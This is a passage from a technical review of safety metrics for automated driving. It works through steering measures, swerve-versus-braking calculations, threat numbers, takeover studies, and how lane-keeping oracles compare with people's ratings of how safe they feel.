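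Entropy was less affected by bends in the Leeds experiment, where it did not differ significantly between straight and curved roads. It was higher than normal both when drivers looked at the side screen and when they counted backwards, but it did not distinguish between the two tasks, which the reversal rate can do through its gap size.

To calculate steering entropy for an ADS, an analyst also has to choose a baseline for normal driving, such as an earlier software version on the same road. Entropy would be good at detecting jitter from a noisy camera, because each steering movement is hard to predict from the last. The slow oscillation in the table would barely affect it, because the steering angle changes smoothly from one reading to the next.

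Steering-wheel speed is simpler to calculate than the reversal rate and needs no gap size. Researchers usually take the root mean square, which gives fast movements extra weight. Yan and colleagues found that strong guidance significantly increased this speed during lane changes, partly because it helped drivers complete them sooner. The researchers counted reversals only while drivers kept their lane, so the experiment does not show which measure is more sensitive.

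Steering speed alone is also not enough to tell small, frequent movements from large, infrequent ones. A wheel that swings 1° to each side once a second and one that swings 10° to each side every 10 seconds both have a root-mean-square speed of 4.4 degrees per second, but their reversal rates are 120 and 12 a minute.

All of these measures use only the angle of the steering wheel, so they cannot show whether the car responded to it. DriveFuzz, a tool by Kim and colleagues that searches for bugs in driving software, compares the steering angle with the car's motion. To detect understeer, it checks for a drop in sideways acceleration while the steering wheel is turned more than 10° and the car is moving faster than 5 km/h. In one simulated run, the car entered a puddle while turning left and slid to the right. If the steering wheel were held still throughout such a slide, the reversal rate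 would be zero.

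## What the measures show when a car brakes hard, swerves or hands over control

An ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a dry road when it detects a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. Its tyres allow about 8 m/s² of acceleration in any direction, and the lane to its left is empty. To stop in 30 metres, it would have to brake at 25² / (2 × 30) = 10.4 m/s², so braking alone cannot prevent a crash. If it braked at 8 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at 43 km/h.

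Steering can prevent the crash. The car has 1.2 seconds before it reaches the obstacle, and a sideways movement of 2 metres is enough to clear an obstacle as wide as itself (1.9 metres). A constant sideways acceleration a moves the car ½at² in t seconds, so the car needs

a = 2y / t² = (2 × 2) / 1.2² ≈ 2.8 m/s²,

where y is the sideways distance. This is about a third of what the tyres allow. Suppose the car swerves at that rate, passes the obstacle, and then steers equally hard the other way until it is travelling straight again. The table shows what each measure records.

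| Measure | Reading | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety potential, braking at 3.4 m/s² | −62 m | far too little room |
| DRAC | 10.4 m/s² at first, 62.5 m/s² with 5 m left | braking cannot prevent a crash |
| Lateral position | 2 m off-centre at the obstacle, 4 m once straight | a large lane-keeping error |
| Steering reversals | three in about 2.4 s | abrupt steering |

All four readings look bad, but the car avoids the crash. DRAC keeps rising during the swerve because it is calculated only from the gap and the closing speed. At the obstacle, 63% of the car's width is outside a 3.5-metre lane, so an out-of-bound oracle with a 50% tolerance would mark the run as a failure.

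With a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, the steering wheel turns about 10° left, 20° right and 10° left again. These three reversals amount to 75 a minute during the manoeuvre, but only 3 a minute when averaged over a one-minute recording. Drivers in the Leeds experiment made more than 3 large reversals a minute in gentle bends.

### What the calculation leaves out

The swerve looks easy partly because the calculation assumes the car responds instantly. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to respond, it has 0.9 seconds left and needs a sideways acceleration of 4.9 m/s². If it takes 0.5 seconds, it needs 8.2 m/s², slightly more than its tyres allow. A real car also takes time to build up sideways acceleration after the wheels turn.

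When the car passes the obstacle, it is still moving sideways at 3.3 metres per second and points almost 8 degrees to the left. If it straightens up at the same rate, it moves another 2 metres to the side, which takes it half a metre beyond the centre of the next lane. If it straightens up at 6 m/s², it moves only another 0.9 metres.

The formula also ignores the car's rotation. In *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) account for this by drawing a rectangle around the car, large enough to contain it at its greatest angle, and requiring that rectangle to clear the other vehicle.

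### When steering needs less road than braking

A car needs v² / (2a_x) metres to stop, where a_x is its braking deceleration. To move y metres sideways at an acceleration of a_y, it needs √(2y / a_y) seconds, during which it travels v√(2y / a_y) metres. The steering distance grows only in proportion to speed, unlike the braking distance, so steering needs less road above some speed. Setting the two distances equal gives

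v = 2a_x √(2y / a_y).

The crossover speed is about 13 metres per second (47 km/h) with braking at 8 m/s², a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² and a shift of 2 metres.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 8.2 m |
| 13.1 m/s | 10.7 m | 10.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 25.0 m | 16.3 m |
| 25 m/s | 39.1 m | 20.4 m |
| 35 m/s | 76.6 m | 28.6 m |

Reaction time adds the same distance to braking and steering, so it does not change the crossover speed, above which steering needs less road than braking. A slippery road lowers the crossover speed because the loss of grip lengthens the braking distance more than the steering distance. If the tyres allow only 3.9 m/s² whether braking or steering, the crossover speed is 7.9 m/s.

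Published crossover speeds vary because researchers make different assumptions. De Iaco and colleagues put the crossover at about 8 metres per second for a stationary object and gentle braking, and higher for stronger braking. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites 18.6 metres per second from Hattori, Ono and Hosoe. One important assumption is whether the car must be travelling straight again when it reaches the obstacle. Requiring this would raise the crossover in the example from 13 to 18.5 metres per second. The similarity to 18.6 may be a coincidence, since Hattori and colleagues used their own vehicle model.

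Most drivers brake in an emergency. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) suggests that steering is less common because it requires the driver to consider more, such as the surrounding traffic. Some models of evasive steering also put braking first. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a 2021 model in which the car may steer only once braking can no longer prevent the collision. At 25 metres per second, this leaves the stretch from 39 to 20 metres before the obstacle, which the car covers in about 0.75 seconds. Below the crossover speed, at which braking and steering need the same distance to avoid a collision, there is no such stretch.

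Steering can also be more comfortable than braking. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) defines collision avoidance as comfortable if either moderate braking or moderate steering leaves enough margin. A car travelling at 25 metres per second needs 92 metres to stop if it brakes at 3.4 m/s². It needs 58 metres to move 2 metres to the side at a sideways acceleration of 0.75 m/s², the limit from the five-passenger smartphone study.

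De Iaco and colleagues use swerving to shorten the minimum gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which normally relies on braking. They calculate the gap for a car that swerves behind a braking vehicle, brakes behind a swerving one, or swerves behind a swerving one. At higher speeds this gap is shorter than the braking gap. They prove that no collision occurs if every vehicle keeps the gap and follows the other rules. The proof requires a free lane or shoulder and assumes that no vehicle brakes and swerves at the same time, which many drivers do in an emergency.

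### Required lateral acceleration and the steer threat number

The sideways counterpart of DRAC is the required lateral acceleration, the constant sideways acceleration that takes the car just clear of an obstacle in the time left. Wang, Popp and Winner (2022), in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving*, calculate it as

a_lat = 2(y − u × TTC) / TTC²,

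where u is the speed at which the car is already moving towards the escape side, relative to the obstacle. The distance y is half the combined width of the two vehicles, adjusted for any offset between them. In the worked emergency a_lat stays at 2.8 m/s² throughout the swerve.

The steer threat number (STN) is this requirement divided by the largest sideways acceleration available. In the example, the STN is 2.8 / 8 = 0.35 and the brake threat number (BTN) is 1.3. Wang and colleagues write that a collision is unavoidable if either number exceeds 1, but in the example steering can still avoid the collision even though the BTN exceeds 1. For Westhofen and colleagues, an STN of 1 or more means only that steering cannot prevent the accident.

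Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, add a reaction time and a safety margin, calculate the requirement for passing the obstacle on each side, and report the smaller one. If the obstacle's centre is half a metre to the right of the car's, passing on the left takes a metre less sideways movement than passing on the right.

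The settings used by Kaul and colleagues make the worked emergency look much worse, although the speed and the gap are the same. With two cars 1.8 metres wide, a margin of 0.5 metres and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car has to move 2.3 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds. The swerve, which needed a third of the available grip in the earlier calculation, now takes 5.7 m/s². This is above the 5 m/s² at which they cap the measure to allow for the risk of rolling over. Braking after the same delay would take 13.9 m/s², above their cap of 10 m/s².

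Kaul and colleagues use these measures to rank perception software's errors by how hard the car would have to brake or steer in response. In one recording, the software missed a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The required braking peaked at 2.4 m/s² and fell to zero as both vehicles stopped. The required lateral acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 4.0 m/s² and stayed high after they had stopped. It stayed high because Kaul and colleagues estimate the time to a collision from every position each vehicle could reach if it accelerated or braked within set limits, and these areas soon overlap when two vehicles are close together. A high lateral value can therefore result from a cautious prediction after the actual danger has passed.

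### Sharing grip between braking and steering

Braking and steering share the tyres' grip, so a car that brakes fully has none left for steering. A moderate swerve still leaves most of the grip for braking. While accelerating sideways at 2.8 m/s², the car in the example can brake at √(8² − 2.8²) = 7.5 m/s². After 1.2 seconds of doing both, it has moved 2 metres sideways and slowed from 25 to 16 m/s, and it is still 5.4 metres short of the obstacle.

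Braking and steering together can prevent a crash that neither could prevent alone. Suppose a car travelling at 11.3 metres per second is 7.7 metres from the obstacle. Its BTN is 1.04 and its STN is 1.08, so neither full braking nor full steering is enough. If it brakes at 4 m/s² and accelerates sideways at 6.9 m/s², which together use the full 8 m/s², it completes the 2-metre shift in 7.4 metres. This advantage is greatest near the crossover speed. At 25 metres per second, the best combination needs only about 0.2 metres less road than steering alone.

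A car whose computer can brake each wheel separately can change direction by braking, so a steering-wheel record would miss part of an evasive manoeuvre. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) describes tests at 65 km/h in which such a car made an emergency lane change by steering, by braking, and by doing both. It moved sideways significantly later with steering alone than with braking alone. These were feasibility tests with a controller that the developers had not tuned extensively, so the delay may not be typical of steering systems.

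### Measures that combine both directions

Wang and colleagues calculate the acceleration the car would need for each available manoeuvre, such as braking in its lane or moving to the left or right, and use the smallest as their measure. If a move to the left also requires braking behind a vehicle in that lane, they combine the two accelerations as √(a_x² + a_y²). They rule out a lane if a vehicle in it is too close, either alongside or approaching from behind.

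In the worked emergency, the result is 2.8 m/s² with the left lane free and 10.4 m/s² with both sides blocked. A car approaching in the left lane at 33 metres per second, whose driver takes 1 second to react, would block the swerve if it was less than 62 metres behind. The 2.8 m/s² result is below the 3.4 m/s² threshold that Wang and colleagues use for a critical situation, so without a reaction time their measure would class the emergency as uncritical. A delay of 0.3 seconds would raise the result to 4.9 m/s², which the measure would class as critical.

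Wang and colleagues applied the measure to recordings of more than 110,500 vehicles on German motorways. They used a TTC-based warning rule to select 111 situations, and their measure rated 7 of these as critical. In one of the other situations, a car's TTC fell to 0.09 seconds, but the car was already changing lanes and never needed more than 0.82 m/s² to stay safe. This is good evidence that a low TTC alone can exaggerate the danger when a car is moving sideways.

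They also present the opposite case, in which their measure reached 3.71 m/s² and they say TTC missed the danger. But TTC fell to 0.98 seconds, which common thresholds of 1 to 2 seconds would flag. Because every situation had already triggered a TTC warning, the comparison cannot show how many dangerous situations TTC misses. The recordings also contain no crashes, so neither measure's assessment can be checked against one.

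Sideways movement affects TTC itself. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) compared the usual calculation along one line with one that includes sideways movement, curves and slopes. The results differed by up to 300% when TTC was above 1.5 seconds and by about 20% when it was below. Even a 20% difference matters for a swerve, because the required lateral acceleration depends on the square of the time left. In the worked emergency example, the car would need 4.3 m/s² instead of 2.8 if the true time were 0.96 seconds instead of 1.2.

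### Warning before a collision becomes unavoidable

A measure is useful as a warning only if it gives the car time to act. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) test for this in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* by finding the moment in a recorded drive after which no manoeuvre could have prevented the crash. A good measure should trigger an alarm before that moment and trigger none on drives without a crash.

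At each moment, their program takes the paths the other vehicles actually followed and searches for one that would have kept the ego vehicle clear of those vehicles, within the limit on combined braking and steering. If no such path exists, the collision was unavoidable. The program represents each vehicle as three overlapping circles and counts any overlap between two vehicles' circles as a collision. Unlike a real-time measure, the result does not depend on predicting the other vehicles' movements, because they are already known.

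The search assumes that the other drivers would have acted the same way whatever the ego vehicle did. Its equations are accurate only for small changes in speed and direction, and the changes in an emergency are probably larger. The basic version does not require the ego vehicle to stay on the road, although a tester can add that condition.

Yan and colleagues used the test on three measures:

- TTC to the vehicle ahead.
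- The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM), which assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and heading, and calculates the least demanding escape for the ego vehicle.
- The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM), developed at NHTSA, which assumes that one other vehicle does the worst thing it can while the ego vehicle responds as well as it can.

The data were 5,050 simulated drives of 400 metres on a straight three-lane motorway, 50 of which ended in a crash. MPrISM detected the largest share of unavoidable collisions but also raised more false alarms. PCM detected more than TTC, and a similar share of its alarms were correct. All three detected fewer collisions when the alarm had to come 0.5 or 1 second before the collision became unavoidable.

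The measures' failures follow from their assumptions. When another car cut in aggressively, TTC gave no warning because that car was not yet in the ego vehicle's lane, and PCM gave none because it predicted that the other car would continue as before and leave room for an escape. MPrISM did raise an alarm, but it also raised false alarms in two harmless manoeuvres because it predicted that a car in or entering the next lane would steer into the ego vehicle. All three measures missed a crash in which both cars moved into the same lane. MPrISM missed it because it represents each car as a single circle, which fits a long vehicle poorly.

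The ranking of the measures is uncertain because it is based on only 50 crashes. The simulated drives also contain one crash every 40 kilometres, far more than real roads, where a much larger share of alarms would therefore be false. Yan and colleagues count any alarm on a drive without a crash as false, even if the drive included a near miss in which a warning would have helped.

They did not test DRAC or the steer threat number, but the worked emergency example gives such a comparison for one case. If the obstacle is visible from far away and the car does not respond, steering at the full 8 m/s² can prevent the crash until 0.71 seconds before impact, when the gap is 17.7 metres.

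| Alarm rule | Gap at the alarm | Time before steering becomes too late |
|---|---|---|
| DRAC of 3.4 m/s² or more | 91.9 m | 2.97 s |
| BTN of 1 or more | 39.1 m | 0.86 s |
| TTC of 1.5 s or less | 37.5 m | 0.79 s |
| Required lateral acceleration of 3.4 m/s² or more | 27.1 m | 0.38 s |
| TTC of 1 s or less | 25.0 m | 0.29 s |
| STN of 1 or more | 17.7 m | none |

A DRAC alarm set at the road designers' value of 3.4 m/s² leaves ample time, but it would also go off in many situations that the driver or software has under control. STN reaches 1 at the last moment when steering can still avoid a collision, so a warning at that value comes too late. If the next lane is blocked, the last moment to brake is when BTN reaches 1, and both TTC alarms in the table come too late.

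### Takeovers in simulators

In a takeover, a human driver takes control back from the automation, sometimes just before a hazard. Researchers often judge the takeover by how hard the car then brakes and how sharply it turns.

In *Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), 32 students watched film clips in a simulator while the car drove itself. Four seconds before the car reached a hazard such as roadworks or a cyclist, the system asked them to take over, and they were expected to change lanes. A takeover began when the driver turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed a pedal by 10%. The researchers recorded the lowest time to collision (TTC) and the highest combined acceleration and jerk between the request and the moment the car's centre crossed into the next lane.

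Drivers who had watched clips that put them in a positive mood had lower peak acceleration and jerk. Du and colleagues interpret this as better takeovers, because lower acceleration means a smoother and safer reaction. The study also included five crashes, for which they treated TTC as not applicable and measured the other quantities over a longer period. A driver who barely reacts before a crash can also have a low peak acceleration, so the measure should be interpreted together with the crash record.

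*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) covers 304 takeovers by 104 people, some at the system's request and some by choice. Its measurements span the 4 seconds after each takeover. Its lateral index is the standard deviation of the car's sideways movement between readings, divided by the mean of that movement. A higher value is meant to indicate less stability. But the index would be the same if every sideways movement were ten times as large, so it measures how uneven the movement is, not how far the car strays.

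Ansar and Farooq also cite a rule by Radlmayr and colleagues that a takeover is unsatisfactory if the combined peak acceleration exceeds 11 m/s². A car with 8 m/s² of grip cannot reach that at any single moment. If the rule combines peak braking and peak sideways acceleration from different moments, the car can reach at most 11.3 m/s². The swerve in the worked example would be satisfactory under this rule by a wide margin.

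Reaction time is the other common criterion. Ansar and Farooq found that participants took an average of 2.63 seconds to react to a takeover request. They multiplied this by 1.35 to allow for surprise and classed any reaction time above 3.55 seconds as unsafe. Drivers with experience of such transitions were less likely to exceed this limit. The researchers left out tasks that led to crashes, so the analysis does not show whether drivers who reacted slowly crashed more often.

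A driver can react quickly and still brake ineffectively. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested a system that kept half of the control after a takeover request, while the lead vehicle braked at 9.8 m/s². In the urgent version, where the lead vehicle began braking at the moment of the request, the lowest TTC was more than 0.2 seconds higher with shared control than without it for 26 of 32 drivers. For one driver it was more than 0.2 seconds lower with shared control, despite a reaction 0.8 seconds sooner, because the braking was less effective. The half weight given to the driver's pedal input may have contributed. One driver is weak evidence of a general pattern, but the case shows that reaction time alone cannot establish that a takeover was safe.

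In *Ozone*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) had ten drivers take over in ten simulated emergencies, with and without a windscreen display that highlighted hazards they had probably overlooked. With the display, the standard deviation of the car's heading fell by 22%, that of its speed fell by 6.5%, and the rate of successful takeovers rose by about 8%. The higher success rate supports the view that steadier driving was an improvement, since lower variation alone could also have meant that drivers failed to swerve when they needed to.

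### Takeovers on real roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver-supervised (Level 2) assistance. To find dangerous cases, they screened 5,781 takeovers in which the car was moving faster than 3 metres per second. The table gives their steering, lane and braking indicators, with times measured from the moment the system disengaged.

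| Indicator | Time window | Threshold | Takeovers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest steering-wheel movement | 0 to 3 s | about 81° per second | 116 of 5,781 |
| Change in turning rate (yaw acceleration) | 0 to 2 s | about 0.16 rad/s² | 111 of 5,521 |
| Largest offset from the lane's centre | −3 to 3 s | 0.85 m | 253 of 4,014 |
| Shortest time to line crossing | 0 to 5 s | 1 s | 151 of 3,820 |
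| Strongest braking | 0 to 3 s | 5 m/s² | 85 of 5,781 |
| Jerk along the road | 0 to 2 s | about 9.4 m/s³ | 116 of 5,781 |
| Combined acceleration | 0 to 5 s | 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) | 148 of 5,526 |

Wang and Zhou set the thresholds for steering speed, yaw acceleration and jerk so that each flagged the most extreme 2% of cases, so those counts do not show how often drivers steered or braked dangerously. The other measures have fixed thresholds. Of these, lane offset flagged the largest share of cases, 6.3%. The window for measuring lane offset starts 3 seconds before the system disengaged, so some of these offsets may be errors by the assistance system that the driver then corrected.

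Time to line crossing is the distance to the lane line divided by the speed at which the car is drifting towards it. Wang and Zhou's formula measures the distance from the car's centre, so it leaves out half the car's width. If a 1.9-metre-wide car drifts at 0.5 metres per second, its side is already 0.45 metres over the line when the formula gives 1 second.

Reviewers then watched 749 of the flagged cases and found the car closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead in 43%, a sharp curve in 16%, and abnormal swaying in only 3%. A case could have several labels, and the paper does not match labels to indicators. Even so, the figures suggest the road often accounts for strong steering.

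The main analysis covers a different set of 6,206 takeovers, from which Wang and Zhou removed turns, lane changes and stops at traffic signals. This makes the braking results easier to interpret but excludes any driver who swerved into the next lane to avoid a hazard. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second. Drivers braked in a short pulse but kept steering for several seconds, so a window of 2 or 3 seconds can capture the main braking and still miss later steering corrections.

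In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision (TTC) fell lower in the 5 seconds after disengagement than in the 5 seconds before. For takeovers with braking, average TTC reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

TTC can fall even while a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision, so a falling TTC does not mean that these drivers braked too little. Wang and Zhou show that TTC starts to rise only when the car's deceleration exceeds twice its DRAC, which equals the squared closing speed divided by the gap. For example, a car closing at 10 m/s from 20 metres away has a DRAC of 2.5 m/s². If it brakes at 4 m/s², it will stop closing in time, but TTC will still fall for the first 0.6 seconds. In the recordings, peak braking was generally stronger than the required deceleration, and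 drivers braked harder when they were closing faster. Both findings suggest that strong braking was often a response to real danger.

### Poor takeover or good escape

The emergency in the worked example could result from a late takeover. Suppose the system asks the driver to take over when the car is 100 metres from the obstacle and 4 seconds from reaching it. A driver who starts to steer 2.8 seconds after the request has 30 metres left. The table compares this driver with three others, each of whom needs to move 2 metres sideways without braking.

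| Driver starts to steer after | Acceleration needed | Highest sideways acceleration before passing or impact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.4 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² | avoids the obstacle |
| 2.8 s | 2.8 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² | avoids the obstacle |
| 3.4 s | 11.1 m/s² | 8 m/s² | crashes |
| never | – | 0 | crashes |

The driver who never responded did best on peak acceleration alone. Among the three who did respond, those who started later had higher peaks, which is why researchers treat a high peak as a sign of a poor takeover. But once the second driver had waited 2.8 seconds, a gentler swerve would have caused a crash, so that driver's peak of 2.8 m/s² reflects both a poor delay and a good escape.

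A tester can separate the two by calculating the required acceleration at the request and again when the driver begins to act. For the second driver, the required acceleration rises from 0.25 to 2.8 m/s², so the delay caused most of the need for a strong response. In the urgent test by Zhou and colleagues, the lead vehicle began to brake at the moment of the request, so even an immediate response had to be strong. If a driver swerves at 2.8 m/s² when the required acceleration is zero throughout, the swerve was unnecessary.

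## Do lane-centring and steering measures match how safe people feel?

Perceived safety is how safe an occupant or observer says or shows they feel, which can differ from the actual crash risk. It matters even if a car drives well, because people who disagree with its driving tend to override it. Some testers treat lane keeping as a sign of good driving in general. *Two is Better Than One*, for example, rates a simulated drive more highly the smaller its maximum offset from the lane's centre. Researchers have to ask or observe passengers to find out whether they agree.

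### Ratings and body signals

Researchers usually measure how safe people feel by asking them after a ride, but people can misunderstand the question or give the answer they think is socially acceptable (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025, *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*).

A single rating also doesn't show how the feeling changed during the ride. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 people videos of 105 scripted motorway encounters, seen from an automated car. The viewers rated the most dangerous moment in each short clip, which produced 141,628 ratings. The researchers then estimated how perceived risk rose and fell around those moments, assuming that each manoeuvre, such as a lane change or hard braking, causes a quick rise and a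 slower fall. They took the shape of this curve from a separate simulator experiment in which people gave continuous ratings.

A rating of the worst moment makes two of the clips look almost the same, because their estimated risk peaked at 5.41 and 5.11 on a scale of 0 to 10. In the first, the car followed another vehicle closely, and the risk stayed at 5.41 throughout. In the second, the lead vehicle braked, and the risk rose and fell again, averaging only 2.78.

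To check the method, He and colleagues took continuous ratings of nine simulator events, kept little more than the highest value in each six-second segment, and reconstructed the rest. The typical error was 0.29 points. All nine events involved a merging vehicle that braked hard, so the check is weaker evidence that the method works for the other three types of encounter in the videos.

Continuous ratings need no reconstruction. Participants turn a knob, move a slider or press harder as they feel less safe. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, warn that such devices can distract people. An experiment that van Elburg and colleagues cite found that separate ratings on a smartphone were more repeatable and less biased than continuous pressing.

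Body signals can be measured without asking participants anything, but they are hard to interpret. Skin conductance rises when people sweat, which they cannot consciously control, but it responds in much the same way to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload. Heart rate is slow to change. In the simulator data that He and colleagues used, it lagged the estimated risk by 2.5 seconds, while the pupils widened 0.4 seconds ahead of the risk. Neither signal reliably showed how unsafe people felt. Across the nine events, peak risk correlated at 0.47 with peak pupil size and −0.35 with peak heart rate, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

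Scarì and colleagues recommend combining methods, such as measuring heart rate or tracking eye movements during the ride and giving a questionnaire afterwards. They also argue that developers should ask the drivers of surrounding cars, who may feel unsafe near an automated vehicle even if its passengers do not.

### Facial expressions

A camera would be convenient for detecting fear because it needs no electrodes and does not interrupt the ride. Van Elburg and colleagues tested this with 32 people in a moving simulator that reproduced the motion of a real car on a test track. The car went round a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign. It drove either calmly or more dynamically, and in some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Participants rated their comfort by turning a knob from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable), while a neural network classified their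 expression in each video frame as neutral or one of six emotions.

The facial analysis covers the dynamic ride with the pedestrian, which caused the most discomfort. Of the 24 participants with usable data, 15 showed no detectable reaction. Of the other nine, eight looked "happy" and four looked "surprised", with some showing both. Fear was never the dominant emotion and made up 0.19% of the network's total confidence scores.

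The network is relatively poor at recognising fear, which it often labels as sadness or surprise. However, van Elburg and colleagues checked the videos themselves and found no visible reactions it had missed. The setting may be a more serious limitation, because nobody could be hurt in the simulator. Many participants said they enjoyed the experience, so some of the smiles may have shown amusement or relief. The experiment is good evidence that a neutral or smiling passenger may feel uncomfortable, but weaker evidence about passengers' expressions in real danger.

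The knob ratings also show a limit of any measure based only on the car's movement. The pedestrian made no significant difference to comfort in the calm style but doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style, even though the car moved in exactly the same way except that it stood still for longer. Lane position, steering reversals and jerk would therefore be the same in the dynamic rides with and without the pedestrian. Van Elburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the consequences of failing to stop, which are much worse when someone is crossing.

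They also trained a network to predict the comfort ratings. Its average error on test data was 1.33 points when it used the car's accelerations, 1.66 when it used skin conductance and 1.35 when it used both. Every participant experienced the same few rides, so the test data contained almost the same movements as the training data. The result therefore does not show that accelerations would predict comfort on another road.

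### The out-of-bound oracle and human ratings

*How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, by Christian Birchler and colleagues, is the most direct test of a lane-keeping oracle against people's judgement. The oracle, called out-of-bound, fails a run when too much of the car leaves its lane. The 50 participants, 37 of them from computer science, watched automated cars in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA.

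In each simulator, participants watched the car on an ordinary screen, then through a virtual-reality headset from outside the car, and then through the headset from the driver's seat. Each stage had a warm-up run, a run without obstacles and a run with obstacles such as speed bumps, posts and other traffic. In a further stage in CARLA, participants controlled the car's speed with a keyboard while the software steered. After each run except the warm-ups, they rated its safety from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe) and explained their rating.

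The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen rating from the first group is higher than one from the second, with ties counted as half. A value of 50% means no difference.

| First group | Second group | Chance that the first is higher | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the oracle | Failed the oracle | 66% | < 0.001 |
| Failed, no obstacles | Failed, with obstacles | 71% | < 0.001 |
| Passed, no obstacles | Passed, with obstacles | 56% | 0.06 |
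| Ordinary screen | Virtual reality | 53% | 0.16 |
| Speed control | No speed control | 60% | 0.013 |
| Speed control, no obstacles | Speed control, with obstacles | 63% | 0.026 |
| No speed control, no obstacles | No speed control, with obstacles | 64% | 0.013 |

People generally agreed with the oracle, but only moderately. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the test treats all ratings as independent even though each participant gave many.

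Obstacles lowered the ratings of failed runs much more than those of passed runs, probably because cars that left the road often hit something. Participants described crashes into posts, and one mentioned flat tyres. The out-of-bound oracle produces the same result whether a car rolls onto empty grass or hits a post, but participants judged these cases differently. One rated a run as safe even though the wheels had been in the grass, because they did not think they would have been in danger. Another gave the same rating to a run in which the car left the road at the end but hit nothing. A separate collision oracle would distinguish these runs from the crashes.

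Birchler and colleagues also give two examples of runs that pass the oracle but look unsafe. In BeamNG.tech, a car ignores a speed bump and approaches solid posts at 50 km/h without leaving its lane. In CARLA, a car stays in its lane but drives through a red light. The researchers offer both as their own illustrations and acknowledge that the light may have changed only after the software had assessed the scene.

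Additional oracles would catch some of these cases. The car that runs a red light would fail the traffic-rule check used by Kim and colleagues. Huai and colleagues note that most earlier tools checked either for collisions or for lane keeping, and they add an oracle that detects when a car drives between two lanes for too long. None of these checks requires a measure of perceived safety, so part of the mismatch that Birchler and colleagues found comes from judging the whole drive by a single rule.

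### Control over speed

Participants rated runs as safer when they could control the speed. Many said having control reassured them, but their ratings may also partly reflect a safer run. In CARLA, the software often ignored stop markings and hit the kerb at a roundabout, and some participants slowed the car at these places. The runs with speed control also came after the other CARLA runs, and one participant said they already knew where the problems were. Researchers could isolate the effect of feeling in control by showing other participants a recording of the same drive.

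Birchler and colleagues conclude that obstacles caused more discomfort when participants controlled the speed, but their figures do not support this. A run without obstacles had a 63% chance of being rated higher than one with obstacles when participants controlled the speed, and a 64% chance when they did not.

Participants also had incomplete control over speed. Several could not stop the car from hitting the kerb or another road user because the software still steered. Ratings of the interactive runs ranged from "very safe" to "very unsafe", even when there were no obstacles.

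### Driving-quality metrics as oracles

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) examined a wider range of measures in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*. Birchler and colleagues report that people's assessments of driving quality in that study correlated with metrics based on the car's lateral position. This supports using lateral position as an oracle and agrees with the moderate link between lane keeping and ratings in the later experiment. Birchler and colleagues suggest that the earlier results may be slightly biased because they did not account for how immersed viewers were. This objection is weak because their own comparison found no significant difference between a screen and a headset.

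A correlation between lane-centring and how safe people feel may come mainly from runs in which the car strayed badly. Almost everyone would rate a car that leaves the road below one that stays on it. The correlation would not by itself show that passengers prefer an offset of 5 centimetres to one of 20, or that they notice the difference.

*DriveJudge* (2026) proposes a general way to test driving metrics against human judgement. People label samples of driving as reasonable or unreasonable, and a good metric should score the reasonable ones higher. Accuracy depends on where the tester sets the pass mark, so the method also calculates the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable sample scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. It separately measures how well the metric detects unreasonable driving, because a metric can do well overall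 and still miss dangerous cases. The validation set contains 1,083 labelled samples.

Testers could apply the same procedure to lane offset or steering reversal rate. To measure perceived safety, they would need to ask people a different question, because someone can consider a car's driving reasonable and still feel uneasy inside it.

### Moving away from oncoming trucks

Drivers rarely follow the lane's centre exactly, and they tend to move away from oncoming traffic, especially trucks. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether passengers in an automated car, who cannot do this themselves, want the car to do it for them.

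They used a simulator with a full car cabin on a moving platform. Of the 42 participants, 10 stopped early because of motion sickness. The other 32 rode along a five-kilometre country road with more than 30 bends and met four oncoming trucks on each drive. They experienced four driving styles, each in clear and in rainy weather:

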